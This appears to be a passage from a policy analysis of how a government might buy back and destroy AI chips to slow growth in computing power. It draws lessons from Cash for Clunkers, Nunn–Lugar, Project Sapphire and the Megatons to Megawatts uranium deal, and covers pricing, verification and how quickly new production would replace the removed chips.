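In the 1990s, the economists Alberini, Harrington and McConnell studied this problem in a smaller programme in Delaware, which offered owners about $500 for an old car. Owners would accept only if the car was worth less than that to them, so the offer tended to attract cars in poor condition with little life left. A higher offer would have brought in better cars, but the government would then have paid the higher price for the poor ones too. This is adverse selection, in which owners know more about their items than the buyer does and sell the ones worth least.

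According to GAO, one Californian programme limited this problem by accepting only cars that officials expected to last at least three more years. It also let the scrapyard and the owner negotiate each car's price.

AI chips would probably have the same problem. Suppose a government offered $18,000 per H100-equivalent and let owners refuse. By the previous section's estimates, a three-year-old H100 could earn about $16,500, so its owner would gain by selling. The government would pay about $45,500 for a B200, but the chip could earn its owner at least $54,000, so the owner would keep it. If owners sold every H100, H200 and older Nvidia chip but no others, the government would spend $86 billion to remove a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

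A single price per chip would work even worse, because it would attract the slowest models first. An A100 with one year left can supply 0.32 H100-equivalents for that year. A B200 with five years left can supply 2.53 throughout that time, or about 40 times as much computing in total.

### Rules for buying chips

The car programmes did not deal with chips, so the rules below are inferences from them.

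A chip buyback would need a cut-off date to stop owners from ordering more chips to sell to the government. But a one-year rule like the American car programme's would be a mistake, because it would exclude chips less than a year old, which matter most and provide about 60% of the world's AI computing power. The government could instead pay the full price for chips delivered before it announced the buyback. For later deliveries, it could pay the invoice price minus a charge for each month of use. Without that charge, a company could buy new chips, use them for several months and then get all its money back.

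Officials would also need evidence that the chips worked and were in use. They could run a test program on the chips for several hours before anyone unplugged them, to check their speed and look for memory errors. Power records from the past few months would show whether the chips had been running. New chips awaiting installation would need an exemption.

Testing would not prevent all adverse selection, because an owner knows which of its chips have been overheating. The government could reduce the problem by buying whole racks or whole sites, so that sellers could not sell only their worst chips. It could also set a separate price for each model and age. Because ownership is concentrated, officials could inspect most of the chips by dealing with a few companies.

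NHTSA checked vehicle identification numbers to prevent double claims. For AI chips, officials could compare serial numbers with the makers' sales records. A serial number on a label is easy to copy, but each recent Nvidia data-centre chip also contains a unique secret digital key, which software can use to confirm that the chip is genuine. Officials would often need the server makers' records too to identify the final owner.

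Car owners also had to hand over an ownership document, but servers do not have one. American lenders usually register their claims on business equipment in public records, so officials could search those records before paying. Otherwise a seller could take the money for chips it had pledged as collateral for a bank loan.

Cash for clunkers shows why the order of payment and destruction matters. A rejected claim could ruin an owner who had to destroy the chips before being paid, since 24,000 B200s cost about $960 million new. But if the government paid in full first, the owner might sell the chips elsewhere. Paying in stages would split the risk between them. The percentages below are only examples.

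1. The owner submits a list of serial numbers. Officials check it and set aside money for the claim at a fixed price.
2. Officials test the chips where they are installed and pay 20%.
3. The owner delivers the chips to a government site. Officials count them and pay another 50%.
4. A contractor disables every chip while inspectors watch. The government pays the remaining 30%.

If the government set the money aside at the start, officials would know how much they had promised before any owner gave up chips, and would avoid the surprise that NHTSA had. The government could also publish the required forms and train applicants before opening the programme, which NHTSA had no time to do. Prompt payment would help sellers, since at 10% interest a 30-day delay on $960 million would cost the owner about $8 million.

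A contractor could quickly disable a chip by drilling through the processor at the collection point, then shred it later, much as dealers ruined engines weeks before a machine crushed the cars. The rules should also cover spare parts, because the high-speed memory attached to an AI chip is valuable and somebody might try to reuse it in another chip. If the government wanted to keep the chips for permitted work instead, it would need guarded storage and regular counts.

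The largest change from the car programme would be to drop the requirement to buy a replacement. Cash for clunkers put one new vehicle on the road for every old one it removed. A similar credit for chips would increase the world's computing power, because an owner who exchanged an A100 for a B200 would end up with almost eight times as much.

Cash could have the same effect less directly, because at the middle price in the previous section, $15,800 per H100-equivalent, the payment for a set of old chips would be just enough to buy the same amount of computing power in new B200s. The government could make sellers promise not to buy or rent replacements for several years, but other companies could still buy those new chips. The government could pay small owners, such as university departments, partly in computing time at an inspected data centre, much as Canada gave some drivers public transport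 vouchers.

A government should also decide how it will measure the result before it starts, a lesson GAO drew from the car program's weak survey. Officials could compare the chips each seller handed in with the seller's plans for retiring old hardware, written before anyone had proposed a buyback. If a company sold 50,000 chips it already planned to retire within six months, the buyback removed at most six months of their use. Researchers could also compare owners just inside and just outside an eligibility limit, as Hoekstra, Puller and West did with cars.

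### How quickly new chips would refill the stock

Even with well-written rules, a buyback would have only a short effect if factories kept making chips at the current pace. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). If the total stock grows at the same rate, the time needed to replace the bought chips follows from a short calculation. Let *S* be the stock on the day of the buyback and *f* the share that the government buys:

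- Chips bought = *f* × *S*
- New chips sold in the next *t* years = *S* × (2.5^*t* − 1)
- New chips have replaced the bought ones when 2.5^*t* − 1 = *f*
- Therefore *t* = ln(1 + *f*) ÷ ln(2.5)

For half the stock, this gives 0.44 years, or about five months. For the whole stock, it gives 0.76 years, or about nine months. This is the same as the doubling time because replacing the entire stock takes as many new chips as doubling it.

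The table also shows what would happen if a government limited production. In the middle column, factories keep selling at today's rate. In the last column, they sell at half that rate.

| Share of the stock bought | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | Sales stay at today's rate | Sales fall to half of today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 1.3 months | 2.6 months |
| 25% | 2.9 months | 3.3 months | 6.5 months |
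| 50% | 5.3 months | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| 100% | 9.1 months | 13 months | 26 months |

The $86 billion purchase of older Nvidia chips described above would fall in the first row, so new chips would make up for it in about 38 days.

The calculation assumes that the stock grows as fast as sales, which is only roughly true. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the stock tripled while new installations grew 2.7-fold. Over the year to late 2026 the stock grew 2.6-fold, which would shorten the time needed to refill the whole stock to 8.7 months. At the average growth rate since 2022, which Epoch AI puts at 3.3-fold a year, refilling it would take seven months.

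Growth might also slow. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the stock only doubled each year, new chips would replace half of it in seven months and all of it in twelve. Chips wearing out would slow the replacement slightly.

A buyback might encourage chip production, because sellers would have cash to spend on new chips and factories might expand to meet the demand. Factories could not expand quickly in the current shortage, so much of the money might go into higher prices instead. A standing government offer to buy used chips at a guaranteed price would also reduce lenders' risk in financing new ones, so cloud companies could borrow more cheaply to expand.

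The delay also shrinks as the stock grows. Suppose the government bought every AI chip in the world today and production continued as before. Without the buyback, the stock would reach 2.5 times its present size in 12 months. With the buyback, reaching that size would take a little over 16 months, a delay of about four and a half months. The stock would reach 6.25 times its present size only about two months late.

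A government could try to hold the stock down by buying the new chips as well. The world has 48 million H100-equivalents today and would add 72 million in the first year. Buying those would cost about $1.1 trillion at the middle price. The bill would probably rise in the second year, because sales would grow faster than prices fell. Paying factories not to make the chips, in effect a production limit with compensation, would be much cheaper, because the government would not have to cover materials and manufacturing.

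Without a limit on production, buying half the stock would cost about $380 billion and could gain a few months. That might give governments time to finish negotiating a pause, but the buyback could not sustain one. It would also have to be very fast. If officials took nine months to buy all the chips on their original list, chipmakers would by then have sold the same amount of new computing power.

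A strict production limit would eventually shrink the stock even if the government bought nothing. Suppose factories cut their sales to a tenth of today's rate and every chip lasted five years. After five years, all the chips in use today would have failed, and the newer ones would together have about 46% of today's computing power. That total would be the same whether the government had bought all the old chips or none. The buyback would therefore matter only during those five years, when the old chips would otherwise still be available for training. Its effect would be largest at the start, so a government using both measures would need to begin the buyback as soon as it limited production.

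## Paying another government to give up its stock: Nunn-Lugar and Project Sapphire

The courts and inspectors that a government can rely on for a buyback at home have no power over chips in another country, so it would have to persuade the government there to give up its stock or to collect chips from private owners. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in the 1990s. It paid contractors to destroy Soviet missiles, bombers and submarines, and it bought bomb-grade uranium from Kazakhstan. The comparisons with AI chips below are inferences.

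### The 1991 law and its budget

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union broke up within months. The breakup left more than 11,000 Soviet warheads on long-range missiles and bombers in four countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Before the breakup, Gorbachev had asked for Western help in dismantling nuclear weapons.

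U.S. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed paying for this from the defence budget, and the Senate agreed by 86 votes to 8. The *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, which contains their amendment, lists three dangers: the weapons might end up with governments that could not keep them safe; somebody might steal, sell or use them; and weapons or expertise might spread to other countries. The law let the president take up to $400 million from existing Pentagon accounts and allowed for repayment in oil or other raw materials.

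At first the programme had more money than it could use. GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) found that, as of July, officials had not yet assigned most of the $400 million to specific projects. Woolf's review for Congress, *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012), explains the delay. Several American agencies had to agree on a policy, and none could spend money in a country before its government signed a legal agreement. Russian secrecy slowed the talks further.

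Congress authorised $400 million a year until 1995. It cut the figure to $300 million in 1996, after a new Republican majority in the House questioned the programme. It then approved between $365 million and $523 million a year until 2012. The total for those 21 years was $8.8 billion. Related programmes at the Energy and State departments brought American spending to more than $13 billion.

### What the programme removed

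The final count comes from the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that managed the programme from 1998. CTR stands for Cooperative Threat Reduction, the programme's official name.

| Item | Stock around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
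| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 60% |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |

These are large numbers for $8.8 billion, but some of the missiles would have gone anyway, because START, a treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, already required deep cuts in long-range weapons. Crews had taken the deactivated warheads in the first row off their missiles or bombers, but Russia could still keep the warheads or reuse their uranium and plutonium. The United States paid for a large store at Mayak, in the Urals, to hold material from dismantled warheads. According to Woolf, more than eight years of negotiation produced no agreement letting Americans confirm where the material had come from.

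A chip purchase could run into the same problem if officials counted chips when the seller unplugged them. Chips should count as removed only if inspectors have watched a contractor destroy them or they remain in guarded storage.

### How the money became dismantlement

The United States gave recipient governments equipment and services rather than cash. For Russia, the Pentagon bought armoured blankets to protect warheads on trains, safer railcars, and more than 26,000 containers for uranium and plutonium. American companies did much of the work under Pentagon contracts. This made the money harder to steal and probably made the programme easier to defend in Congress, since American firms benefited.

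The legal basis was an "umbrella" agreement with each country. The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD* ("safe, secure dismantlement") *Program* (1992) covered Russia for an initial seven years, and the two governments extended it twice. Narrower agreements under it described each type of work and set a spending limit.

The umbrella agreement dealt with several practical matters that a chip purchase abroad would also raise:

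- **Use.** Russia could not use the equipment for any other purpose, or pass it to anybody else, without written American consent.
- **Tax.** Russia could not tax the work or charge customs duties on imported equipment. Otherwise part of the aid would have gone straight to the Russian treasury.
- **Liability.** Russia gave up most claims against the United States and its contractors for accidents, and took responsibility for claims by third parties.
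- **Inspection.** American officials could examine the equipment and its records during the agreement and for three years afterwards.

Liability caused the most trouble. Russia later argued that contractors should at least pay for damage from sabotage, and the dispute nearly ended the arrangement in 2006. The two sides settled it days before the agreement expired. Destroying chips is much less dangerous than handling rocket fuel, so accidents would matter less in a chip purchase. But a contractor that shut down a shared data centre might face claims from the centre's customers, so the two governments would need to decide in advance who would pay.

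Before the United States could provide any aid, the president had to certify to Congress that the recipient was "committed to" six things, including spending substantial resources of its own on dismantlement, letting the United States verify the results, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed. The wording left a lot of room for judgement. President Clinton certified Russia for years despite doubts about its compliance with the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, because President Yeltsin had promised to resolve them. In 2002 the Bush administration had the same information but refused to certify Russia. This blocked new contracts and stalled many projects until Congress let the president waive the conditions.

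A chip agreement could use a condition that is easier to check, such as a limit on the seller's total computing power. But enforcing any condition by stopping payment can delay the destruction that the money was meant to fund. In 2002, while the United States withheld money over biological weapons, Russian missiles that contractors could have destroyed stayed where they were.

### A fuel plant with no fuel

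The programme's best-known failure involved missile fuel. Russia asked for help getting rid of 30,000 tonnes of heptyl, a toxic liquid fuel, and 123,000 tonnes of the chemicals that burn with it. Its storage tanks were full, so it could not empty more missiles. The Pentagon first offered incinerators, then decided to build a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that would turn heptyl into commercial chemicals.

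In early 2002, when the plant was almost finished, American officials learned that Russia had been using the heptyl to launch rockets. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) reports that Russia launched 34 heptyl-fuelled rockets in 1990 but only 20 in 1992, so the fuel looked like waste when the two governments planned the project. Commercial launches picked up from 1996. Between 1995 and June 2002, Russia launched 102 of these rockets, burning 12,500 tonnes of heptyl, and it may have used far more to test engines.

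By July 2002 the United States had spent $85.4 million on the Krasnoyarsk plant, $10.1 million on a second project for the other chemicals, and at least $41.7 million on transport and storage. Guarding and maintaining the unused plant cost another $197,000 a month, and officials expected to get about $3 million from selling its most valuable parts.

The Inspector General found that Russia had never formally promised to deliver the heptyl. The agreements also set no penalty for failing to deliver it. Americans could not inspect the fuel tanks, and they could carry out only three audits a year, each with 30 days' notice. When auditors visited, they checked the serial numbers on the transport containers but not the contents. The United States had also made its agreement with the wrong part of the Russian government. Its partner, eventually the space agency, did not control the fuel, which belonged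 to the defence ministry.

In December 1992 Russian officials had told the Pentagon that they planned to use about 3,000 tonnes for space launches, but nobody at the Pentagon listed this as a risk to the project.

Heptyl resembles AI chips more closely than warheads do, because it had a civilian use and its value could rise. A government might agree to give up 30,000 chips when rental prices were low, then decide to keep using them if prices doubled. A chip agreement would therefore need to list serial numbers, bind whichever ministry or company controlled the chips, and let inspectors count them before the buyer spent much money. It should also set a short deadline, since seven or eight years gave Russia time to find another use for the fuel.

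### A plant with no land

A second project failed before construction of the main plant began. In 1997 the Pentagon gave the defence company Lockheed Martin a $52.4 million contract to build a plant that would burn about 17,500 tonnes of solid fuel from 916 Russian missile motor cases. Environmental concerns in Perm, the first site, led the two governments to move the project to Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, in 1998.

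People there objected too, and in January 2003 Russia told the Pentagon that it could not provide the land. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003) reports that spending had reached $99.7 million by then, almost twice the value of the original contract. The agreement with Russia had not mentioned the plant or made anyone responsible for obtaining the site.

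GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) puts the combined cost of the two failures at almost $200 million. That was just under 4% of the $5.1 billion that Congress had provided for the programme by 2003, so most of the money went to completed work. The Pentagon learned from the failures and agreed to reimburse Russia for destroying solid fuel only after the fuel had burned, which moved the risk of delay to Russia.

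The same rule would suit a chip purchase. Destroying chips doesn't require a special plant, so the seller could start almost immediately and be paid soon.

### Whether the aid freed money for new weapons

Some members of Congress opposed the programme from the start. Senator Malcolm Wallop argued in 1991 that if Americans paid to dismantle old weapons, Moscow could spend its own money on new ones.

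Providing equipment in place of cash does not fully answer this objection. It stops officials from pocketing the aid, but a government that receives a crane it had planned to buy can spend the price of the crane on something else. How much money the aid frees depends on what the recipient would otherwise have done:

- Money freed = aid × the share of the work that the recipient would have paid for itself

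If the United States spent $400 million on work and Russia would otherwise have paid for a quarter of it, the aid freed $100 million of Russia's own money. The aid freed nothing if Russia would have done none of the work.

In the 1990s the share was probably small. In July 1994 workers at Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories had not been paid for three months, according to an embassy cable published by the National Security Archive (2014), a research library in Washington. A government that could not pay its nuclear weapons workers was unlikely to spend much on dismantling old submarines. Russia began deploying a new intercontinental missile, the Topol-M, in 1997, but for the first decade it added ten or fewer a year, while the American programme eliminated an average of almost 50 old missiles a year.

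The objection became stronger as Russia grew richer. By 2013 Russia was willing to pay for the remaining missile destruction itself, so further American money would have freed almost as much Russian money for other purposes.

Supporters also argued that the aid benefited Americans directly. Senator Joe Biden said the United States would be "assisting ourselves". On this view, the programme could be worthwhile even if it freed some Russian money for other uses, because a dismantled missile could no longer hit an American city.

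Wallop's objection would apply more strongly to a chip purchase than to Nunn–Lugar, which mostly paid to destroy, move and guard weapons and their materials, not to buy them. Shredding a chip costs almost nothing, so nearly all the payment would be for the chip's value, and the seller could spend it on anything, including more chips. Paying in hospital equipment or natural gas would help little, because the seller could cut its own spending on those things and use the savings to buy chips. The only reliable safeguard would be to stop the seller from getting new chips.

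### Ukraine's bargain

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined. In 1992 it promised to send them to Russia, but many Ukrainian politicians wanted something in return. They pointed out that the uranium inside was valuable, and they worried about Russia.

The presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed in January 1994 that Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia, which would dismantle them and supply low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. Russia and Ukraine made their first deliveries in parallel. Over ten months, Ukraine was to hand over at least 200 warheads and Russia was to provide fuel containing 100 tonnes of uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million for this, which it would later deduct from its payments for Russian uranium. Russia also forgave some of Ukraine's energy debts.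 In March the Clinton administration raised its offer to Ukraine to $700 million, half for dismantlement and half for economic aid.

The last part of the bargain was a political agreement, the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators insisted on calling these promises "assurances" because they did not want an obligation to defend Ukraine. The signatories had to consult one another if a dispute arose and go to the United Nations Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

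By June 1996 all the warheads had left. Woolf notes that the Clinton administration and some analysts credited American aid with giving Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan a reason to give up their weapons.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Many Ukrainians now regard the 1994 deal as a mistake, and in 2023 Clinton expressed regret for persuading Ukraine to accept it. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons because nothing else would reliably deter Russia. Defenders of the deal reply that Moscow held the launch codes and that Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of the weapons and maintain them. They add that Ukraine would have lost Western support just when its economy was collapsing. Ukraine may have had no good alternative in 1994 and still have received too little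 protection for what it gave up.

Ukraine received the fuel and much of the money within a few years, and could use them before anyone could change their mind. The security promise had to last indefinitely, and Russia, one of the countries that made it, broke it after 20 years. A government selling its chips today would know this history, so it would probably demand cash or goods at handover and give little weight to promises about the future.

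Unlike warheads, chips become obsolete within a few years, so a country that sold them would mainly lose its ability to run AI systems without foreign permission. Buyers might offer computing time at data centres abroad, much as Russia offered reactor fuel, but the host country could cut off access in a dispute. The seller could reduce that risk by insisting on contracts with data centres in several countries.

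### The end of the Russian programme

The umbrella agreement with Russia expired in June 2013. Horner and Collina report in *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* that a narrower pact replaced it and Russia took over the cost of destroying its remaining missiles and chemical weapons. Oil had cost more than $100 a barrel for most of the previous two years, and Russia no longer needed the aid. Western experts said Russia had also resented depending on Washington. Paul Walker, a former congressional staffer, thought the Russians had decided that the money was not "worth the foreign intrusion".

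The new pact let Russia go to court, as it had long wanted, if it believed that an American contractor owed it damages and the two governments could not agree within 90 days. But cooperation soon declined, and by November 2015 it had "nearly stopped", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

Russia accepted foreign inspectors at its most secret sites largely because it was poor, and it stopped once it could afford to refuse them. Any chip agreement that relied on the seller's need for money would be similarly fragile. Buying and destroying the chips quickly would be safer than paying a government every year to leave them switched off.

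### Project Sapphire

The uranium purchase from Kazakhstan was much closer to a buyback. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire*, Kazakh officials found the material in 1992 while working out what the Soviet military had left behind. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan, held about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, around 90% uranium-235, from an abandoned Soviet submarine project. FRONTLINE's *Project Sapphire* estimates that this was enough for 25 bombs of the type dropped on Hiroshima.

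Andy Weber, a diplomat at the American embassy, was the first US official to learn of the uranium. The US government believed that Iran and Iraq were looking for bomb material in the region. In March 1994 Weber visited the plant with Elwood Gift, an engineer from the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, to see the uranium and take samples. The laboratory had analysed the samples by July.

The governments negotiated in secret. According to Kazakh accounts cited in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*, President Nursultan Nazarbayev started the project and Russia knew all about it. Kazakhstan was keen to cooperate. In *Operation Sapphire* (2020), an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, the American diplomat Janet Bogue describes the United States itself as the main obstacle, which frustrated embassy staff. US agencies were still arranging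 money at the last moment, and secured funding for the team's interpreters only the day before the interpreters left.

The team had 31 members, most of them technicians from the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report* gives the dates for most of the steps below.

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakh officials find the uranium | 1992 | – |
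| Americans see it and take samples | March 1994 | – |
| American experts survey the plant | 3–6 August | 4 days |
| The team flies in | 8–10 October | 3 days |
| The team sets up its equipment | By 13 October | 3 days |
| The team repacks the uranium | 14 October–11 November | 29 days |
| The team rests and packs up | 12–15 November | 4 days |
| Weather and faulty aircraft delay departure | 16–19 November | 4 days |
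| Two aircraft fly the uranium to the United States | 20–21 November | 2 days |
| The US government announces the operation | 23 November | – |

The uranium, some of it metal and some powdery waste, was mixed with other materials in 1,032 containers, which weighed about 2,200 kilograms in all. The technicians worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, to transfer everything to 448 containers that were safe to fly. The aircraft refuelled in the air three times to avoid landing in another country. Trucks then took the uranium from an air base in Delaware to Tennessee, where the government planned to dilute it.

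The physical work took six weeks, but the decision to do it came at least seven months after the first American visit. The after-action report also criticises the team leader for inexperience and team members for discussing secret details where hotel guests could hear.

Kazakhstan received cash and goods. The two governments did not announce the price, but later estimates range from about $10 million to just under $30 million, or roughly $17,000 to $50,000 per kilogram. A kilogram of bomb-grade uranium therefore cost about as much as one H100 did in 2025. An illegal buyer might have offered far more, but Kazakhstan wanted good relations with the United States and was giving up all the nuclear weapons on its territory.

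### How well the comparison fits chips

Kazakhstan could not easily use the uranium because it had no weapons programme or submarines that needed it. Guarding it cost money and a theft would have been a disaster, so selling it removed a problem. AI chips, by contrast, bring in money. A state that rented out 10,000 three-year-old H100s with their servers could make about $95 million a year after running costs, by the estimate used earlier, which is at least three times what Kazakhstan received in total. Kazakhstan opened a national supercomputer with Nvidia H200 chips in 2025, and its government presented the machine as an achievement.

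Missiles were also easier to count than AI chips. START required both sides to declare their missiles, bombers and launchers, and satellites could check many of the figures, so the United States knew roughly how much there was to destroy before it paid for anything. No treaty makes countries declare their AI chips, and a country could move chips between buildings without satellites detecting it. The heptyl case shows what can happen when nobody counts an item, even in a programme that kept good records of missiles. The buyer's risk would be greatest if the seller hid some of its own chips and sold the rest.

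The third difference is that China is richer than Russia was. At the end of 1994, Russia's foreign reserves were below $10 billion, so $400 million a year for the former Soviet countries was a useful sum. China now has reserves of more than $3 trillion. Buying all the chips in China would cost about $76 billion at the middle price used earlier, more than eight times the $8.8 billion that Congress authorised for the Pentagon's programme over 21 years. That $8.8 billion would buy about 560,000 H100-equivalents, or just over 1% of the world's stock.

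If the United States bought a rival's chips and installed them in American data centres, it would gain computing power at the rival's expense. This kind of gain hardly mattered in 1994, because the United States already had hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium and another 600 kilograms made no difference to its power. Other countries would probably insist that the buyer destroy the chips where they stood or store them on neutral ground. A possible model for neutral storage is Kazakhstan's offer to hold Iran's enriched uranium at Ulba as part of a peace deal between Iran and the United States, which RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports. Stored chips would lose value much faster than uranium, so the owner would want payment in advance.

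Chips are easier in one respect, because most countries, including Kazakhstan, have no factory that can make advanced AI chips. If the United States and the few other places that supply these chips agreed to stop sales to a country that had sold its stock, that country could rebuild it only by smuggling. China is the main exception among likely sellers, because Huawei makes AI chips there.

### Where another state might plausibly pay

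The United States and China, which together have about 82% of the world's AI computing power, would almost certainly not sell their chips to each other. Both can afford to compensate their own chip owners, and neither would want its stock to depend on a rival's money. They would be more likely to agree on matching cuts, with inspectors from both countries watching the destruction and each government paying its own chip owners. The United States likewise paid to eliminate its own missiles under START.

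Britain, Japan, South Korea and the larger members of the European Union could also pay for their own buybacks. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are rich and are buying chips to build AI industries, so cash would be a weak incentive. The American government has more influence over them through export licences, since it can deny them the next generation of chips.

The remaining candidates are poorer countries with modest stocks and no advanced chip industry. A purchase seems most plausible where the government owns the chips, the project has disappointed or become too expensive to run, and the country needs outside money for something else. Buying a state cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $320 million at the middle price, less than one year of the early Nunn–Lugar budget. The seller might ask for more, because the complete data centre would have cost about $1 billion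 if it cost as much per H100-equivalent as Amazon's site in Indiana.

Countries such as Malaysia are different because foreign companies own many of the chips there. A buyer would have to pay those companies for the hardware and might also have to compensate the Malaysian government for lost taxes and electricity sales. If the owner were American, the US government could negotiate with the company at home while asking Malaysia for permission to inspect the site and remove the chips.

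Countries other than the United States and China together have about 18% of the world's AI computing power, or 8.6 million H100-equivalents. Buying all of it would cost roughly $140 billion, but richer governments and American companies control much of it. Buying chips from poorer governments would probably cost a few billion dollars. The United States and China could share that cost through a joint fund, so that a small country could sell its chips without appearing to take sides.

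## Recovering the cost through permitted use: the Megatons to Megawatts deal

A government that bought AI chips could recover some of the money by putting them to permitted work. The United States and Russia financed the Megatons to Megawatts deal, a far larger uranium purchase than Project Sapphire, in roughly this way. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium into reactor fuel between 1995 and 2013. An American company bought the fuel and resold it to power companies, so the final users paid most of the cost.

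### The agreement and its headline figures

Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed the idea in a New York Times article on 24 October 1991, according to Columbia University's *Thomas L. Neff*. The Soviet Union would dissolve two months later. Its nuclear industry was running out of money, and START already required it to retire thousands of warheads. According to Pavlov and Rybachenkov's *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, Russia wanted to dilute the uranium at home because the exact mix of isotopes in its weapons uranium was secret and the work would keep its nuclear plants busy.

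The two governments signed the agreement in February 1993, and each appointed a company to carry it out. Russia chose Tenex, its state exporter of nuclear products. The United States chose the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a new government-owned company that had taken over the Energy Department's enrichment business. The first fuel arrived in June 1995 and the last in December 2013.

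Both governments agree on the 500 tonnes, about 40% of the highly enriched uranium that Russia was thought to hold at the end of 1994. The other well-known figures are less exact:

- The "20,000 warheads" are a conversion at 25 kilograms of uranium each. Nobody counted warheads, and Neff himself has also used 25,000.
- Pavlov and Rybachenkov give $17 billion as a preliminary upper figure for Russia's total revenue. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) describes USEC's purchases as an $8 billion programme. Most of the difference presumably came from natural uranium, which Russia sold separately.
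- USEC's *Final Megatons to Megawatts Shipment Completes Historic Program* (2013) says the fuel produced nearly 10% of American electricity from the late 1990s. Nuclear power supplied about 20%, so this would require half of all reactor fuel. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013) puts the programme's share of the enrichment that reactors needed at about one-third, which implies closer to 7% over the whole period.

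### Diluting the uranium

Russia mixed the weapons uranium (about 90% uranium-235) with a "blendstock" containing 1.5%, and the same total amount of uranium-235 had to come out as went in. For 1 kilogram of weapons uranium, *x* kilograms of blendstock and fuel at 4.4%:

- 0.90 × 1 + 0.015 × *x* = 0.044 × (1 + *x*)
- *x* = (0.90 − 0.044) ÷ (0.044 − 0.015) ≈ 29.5 kilograms
- Fuel produced = 1 + 29.5 = 30.5 kilograms

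At that ratio, 500 tonnes would yield 15,259 tonnes of fuel. World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* reports this exact total, so somebody may have calculated it from the same percentages instead of adding up shipments. USEC says only that it bought more than 14,000 tonnes. A total below 15,259 tonnes is plausible because power companies ordered fuel of different strengths, and stronger fuel needs less blendstock. By October 2000, about 103 tonnes of weapons uranium had become 3,010 tonnes of fuel, with an average strength of about 4.5%. That is 29.3 kilograms of fuel per kilogram of weapons uranium, which would give about 14,700 tonnes from the full 500.

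To dilute the weapons uranium, Russia used depleted uranium, the waste from earlier enrichment, which it first enriched to 1.5%. According to World Nuclear News, the enrichment took about half the capacity of one Russian plant. Natural uranium would have been simpler to use, but the mixture might then have contained too much uranium-234, an isotope that makes fuel less effective.

### How each side checked the other

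The United States wanted proof that Russia was diluting weapons uranium and not selling ordinary fuel. Russia wanted proof that the United States was burning the fuel in reactors and not enriching it again for weapons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) describes the American checks in Russia:

1. Warhead parts arrived at a processing plant in sealed containers. American monitors inspected the seals and documents, then measured the uranium without opening the containers.
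2. Workers cut the parts into shavings, and the monitors checked that these matched the first measurement.
3. Workers burned the shavings to make an oxide. The monitors watched and put American seals on the canisters.
4. A plant turned the oxide into a gas and mixed it with gaseous blendstock. From 1999, American instruments on the pipes continuously measured the flow and its enrichment.

The portable detectors measured enrichment by counting gamma rays of a particular energy that uranium-235 emits. The rate of these gamma rays rises in proportion to the enrichment. Monitors took 2,500 to 3,000 measurements a year. Russian technicians operated the detectors while the Americans watched.

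GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that about one-third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 had left Russia before the checks were in place, because the US government had decided that getting the uranium out quickly mattered more than having them. It also found that the agreement gave Americans no access to the sites where Russia dismantled warheads. Russia accepted the stronger checks, including the instruments on the pipes, only after USEC agreed to pay $100 million in advance for later deliveries.

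Russian monitors had similar rights at American enrichment plants and fuel factories, and visited them seven times between 1996 and 1998. Thomas (2013) notes that checks in the United States would continue until all the Russian-origin fuel had left the sites, probably in 2015.

The US Energy Department spent about $44 million on monitoring from 1994 to 1998, or about 6% of what USEC paid Russia for enrichment over those years.

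### Where the money came from

The price of reactor fuel covers the natural uranium and the work of enriching it, which the industry measures in separative work units (SWU). The contract priced Russia's fuel as if Russia had made it from natural uranium, although it had not.

At full pace, 30 tonnes of weapons uranium a year produced fuel that would otherwise have required 5.5 million SWU and about 9,000 tonnes of natural uranium. Each kilogram of weapons uranium therefore replaced 183 SWU and 300 kilograms of natural uranium. The governments settled on a price of $82.10 per SWU in May 1993, according to Timbie.

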